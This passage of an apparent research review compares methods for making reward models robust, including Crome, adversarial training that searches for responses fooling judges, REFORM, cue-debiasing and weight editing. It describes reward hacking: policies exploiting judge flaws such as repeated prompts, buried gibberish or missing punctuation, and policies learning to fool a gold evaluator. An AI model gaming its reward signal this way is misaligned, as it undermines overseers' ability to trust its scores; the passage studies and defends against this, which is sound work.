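| 32 | 44.8 | 21.9 | 33.3 | 67 |

The results against a judge trained with response mixing were almost identical. Crome's lead grew with N only because ties became rarer, while its share of the comparisons with a winner stayed the same. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the growing lead as robustness to rare shortcuts that appear only in large samples, but the results show only that Crome is a better judge at every N, not that its advantage increases with selection pressure. Best-of-32 selection is also mild, at 2.5 nats.

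The safety results fit their interpretation better. When the judges selected responses to harmful prompts, Crome's lead in avoiding harmful answers grew from at most 0.6 percentage points at N = 2 to more than 2 points at N = 32.

On fixed pairs in which the correct answer was at least 20 tokens shorter, Crome was right 83.1 per cent of the time and the ordinary judge 65.3 per cent. Yet policies trained on Crome's preferences wrote answers only about 4 per cent shorter than policies trained on the ordinary judge's. When inputs were altered, Crome beat response mixing on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, and by 9 points on average over all 23. But it was 31 points less accurate when the alteration appended code to a response, and an optimizer would need only that one weakness to exploit the judge.

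### How much of Crome's gain comes from the reasons?

Crome's judge writes no text when judging, so extra computation per verdict cannot explain its results. On RewardBench it scored 87.8, compared with 81.2 for the ordinary judge and 82.5 for response mixing. When all three were scalar reward models, Crome scored 85.5, the ordinary judge 79.1 and response mixing 83.5, so Crome's lead over response mixing was 2 points instead of 5.3.

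To test whether the attributes matter, Srivastava and colleagues replaced them with five that usually should not affect quality: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. The new judge scored 4.6 points lower than Crome's, which suggests that about two-thirds of the gain over the ordinary judge depends on relevant attributes. But this control may exaggerate their value, because pairs built around formatting or length can teach a judge to reward those features. Shuffled reasons would not have that effect.

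They also tested whether Crome merely passes on the oracle's knowledge. Gemini itself scored 85.0 as a judge, below the 87.9 of the judge trained with its help. But the trained judge had also learned from the original preference data, so it could have surpassed Gemini by combining the two sources. With the weaker Gemma 3 27B as the oracle, the trained judge scored 85.2. The oracle's knowledge therefore accounts for at least part of the gain.

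The amount of data does not seem to explain Crome's higher score. Response mixing still scored 82.6 when given 50 per cent more data, and Crome still scored 86.0 with a third less data. Both groups used the same base model. However, the test matched only the amount of data and the computing it required, not the cost of human explanations, since no person wrote any.

Part of Crome's success also comes from pairs that need no reasons. When trained on only the edited answers, its judge was 7 points less accurate than response mixing on RewardBench's hard conversations, where many wrong answers are designed to look good. Adding the tied pairs, which use unrelated questions, put it 0.7 points ahead.

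### Training on the judge's own errors

Explanations cover the mistakes that people think to mention. Adversarial training instead searches for the judge's mistakes and adds them to its training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking policy by reinforcement learning to find responses that one judge scores highly and a second judge scores very low. With R₁ and R₂ for the two scores, the attacker's reward is

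R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ exceeds the average score of ordinary responses, and R₁ minus a large constant otherwise

The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so a low score from the second judge counted heavily. They added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data, pairing each one, as the rejected response, with an ordinary response, and retrained the judge from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another.

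Human annotators confirmed that the attack fooled three leading reward models in 79 to 100 per cent of cases. One model rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, another overlooked gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies against the hardened 8-billion-parameter judge and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator. The gold score peaked only slightly higher than with an ordinary judge, but it hardly declined after the peak. In a second experiment with human preference data, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps. Training was also more stable with the hardened judge than with response mixing, the strongest rival method. The hardened judge was only 0.7 points more accurate than the ordinary judge on RewardBench, so a test on fixed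 pairs would not have shown most of the benefit.

The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. It also cannot find errors that both judges share, and two judges trained on the same labels may well learn the same shortcut from them. Explanations could help most with such shared errors. The gold evaluator has a weakness too, since it was one of the three models that the attack had fooled.

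Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose a less demanding search called REFORM. A policy that normally writes good responses generates one token at a time, and at each step the search picks a likely token that lowers the judge's score. The result should be a good response that the judge underrates. To find bad responses that the judge overrates, the search uses a policy trained to write bad responses and picks likely tokens that raise the score. They searched from 5 per cent of the training pairs, which increased the data by about 10 per cent, whereas response mixing made the same dataset eight times as large.

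Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness with padding, repetition, misspelt harmful words and harmful words in capitals. They report an average improvement of 35 to 45 per cent, although the judge handled capitals slightly worse than before. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on the other. In best-of-16 selection and policy training, response quality stayed the same or rose slightly. They stopped the reinforcement learning early, so they did not test whether REFORM delays overoptimization.

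### Removing a known bias

When developers already know the bias, they can set the rewards so that a model gains nothing by following it. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added to each training question a claim that most people choose a particular answer. The claim was right half the time. During reinforcement learning, the model received a bonus for answering correctly when the claim was wrong and a penalty for following a wrong claim. It received no bonus for agreeing with a correct claim. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent on subjects not used in training.

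| Test condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 77.0 | 84.4 |
| Most people supposedly choose the wrong answer | 70.1 | 83.3 |
| Experts supposedly support the wrong answer | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Irrelevant information favours the wrong answer | 45.9 | 85.0 |
| The right answer comes second | 47.7 | 40.9 |

The model had trained only on claims about majority opinion, so the improvement with irrelevant information shows transfer. The training transferred little to claims about experts and not at all to the order of the answers. About half of the improvement in the second row may reflect better general accuracy. The training also needed a balance of right and wrong claims. When every claim in training was wrong, the model learned to oppose the majority and changed its answer more often when the majority was right.

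For comparison, the study included another model trained to copy correct reasoning about the same questions. In a sample of its reasoning, 89 per cent of cases contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12 per cent applied knowledge of the subject. It still answered 80.5 per cent of questions correctly when the majority was wrong, so its written reasoning was a poor guide to its accuracy. All these tests used multiple-choice questions, and Wang and colleagues leave open-ended judging to future work.

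A scalar reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its last layer, so editing the weights can remove a bias without further training. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs in which a flawed response had fooled the judge. They found the direction in which the judge's internal numbers for the flawed response differed from those for the good one, and removed that direction from the weights. Across eight reward models, this raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw by 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. The tests used fixed pairs, so they show that the judges lost known weaknesses but don't rule out that a new search would find others.

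### A fair comparison

An experiment could separate these explanations by training five judges from the same base model, with the same training method and number of steps.

| Training data | What its result would show |
|---|---|
| Bare labels, with the savings spent on more labels | What the same annotation budget achieves without reasons |
| Labels from annotators who explained, without the explanations | The effect of more careful labels |
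| The same labels, with explanations shuffled between examples | The effect of extra text and longer outputs |
| The same labels, plus a stronger model's verdicts | The effect of that model's knowledge |
| The same labels, with the correct explanations | The effect of their content, compared with the other four |

The fourth judge is needed only if a stronger model writes or edits the explanations. A sixth judge, trained adversarially, would show whether the money is better spent on finding its errors than on explaining labels.

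The researchers would then train several policies against each judge, continuing each run until the gold evaluator's score fell or the run reached a generous limit. They would plot the judge's score against the gold score over the whole run. The gold evaluator should come from a different model family and have no part in writing the explanations. People should also read samples from the end of each run, because in the adversarial study annotators confirmed 83 per cent of the attacks on one reward model, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24 per cent.

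Crome comes closest to the judge training that a full test would need, because it used irrelevant attributes, matched data budgets and tested the oracle directly. But it had no human explanations and didn't train a policy until its quality fell. The study of reasoning judges on general requests comes closest on policy training, because its runs were long and it compared judges trained to copy reasoning with judges rewarded only for their scores. But it had no mismatched reasons, and its policies learned to fool the gold evaluator. R-Align and the related studies changed little besides the reward for reasons, but their policy training was short. Bukharin and colleagues ran the kind of policy test these studies need, but on judges that weren't trained on reasons.

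Computing costs are not the main obstacle. Training five 8-billion-parameter judges three times each, with policy runs three times the normal length, would take about 9,000 GPU-hours at the speeds Bukharin and colleagues report. This would cost roughly $23,000 at the price Srivastava and colleagues quote, excluding annotations.
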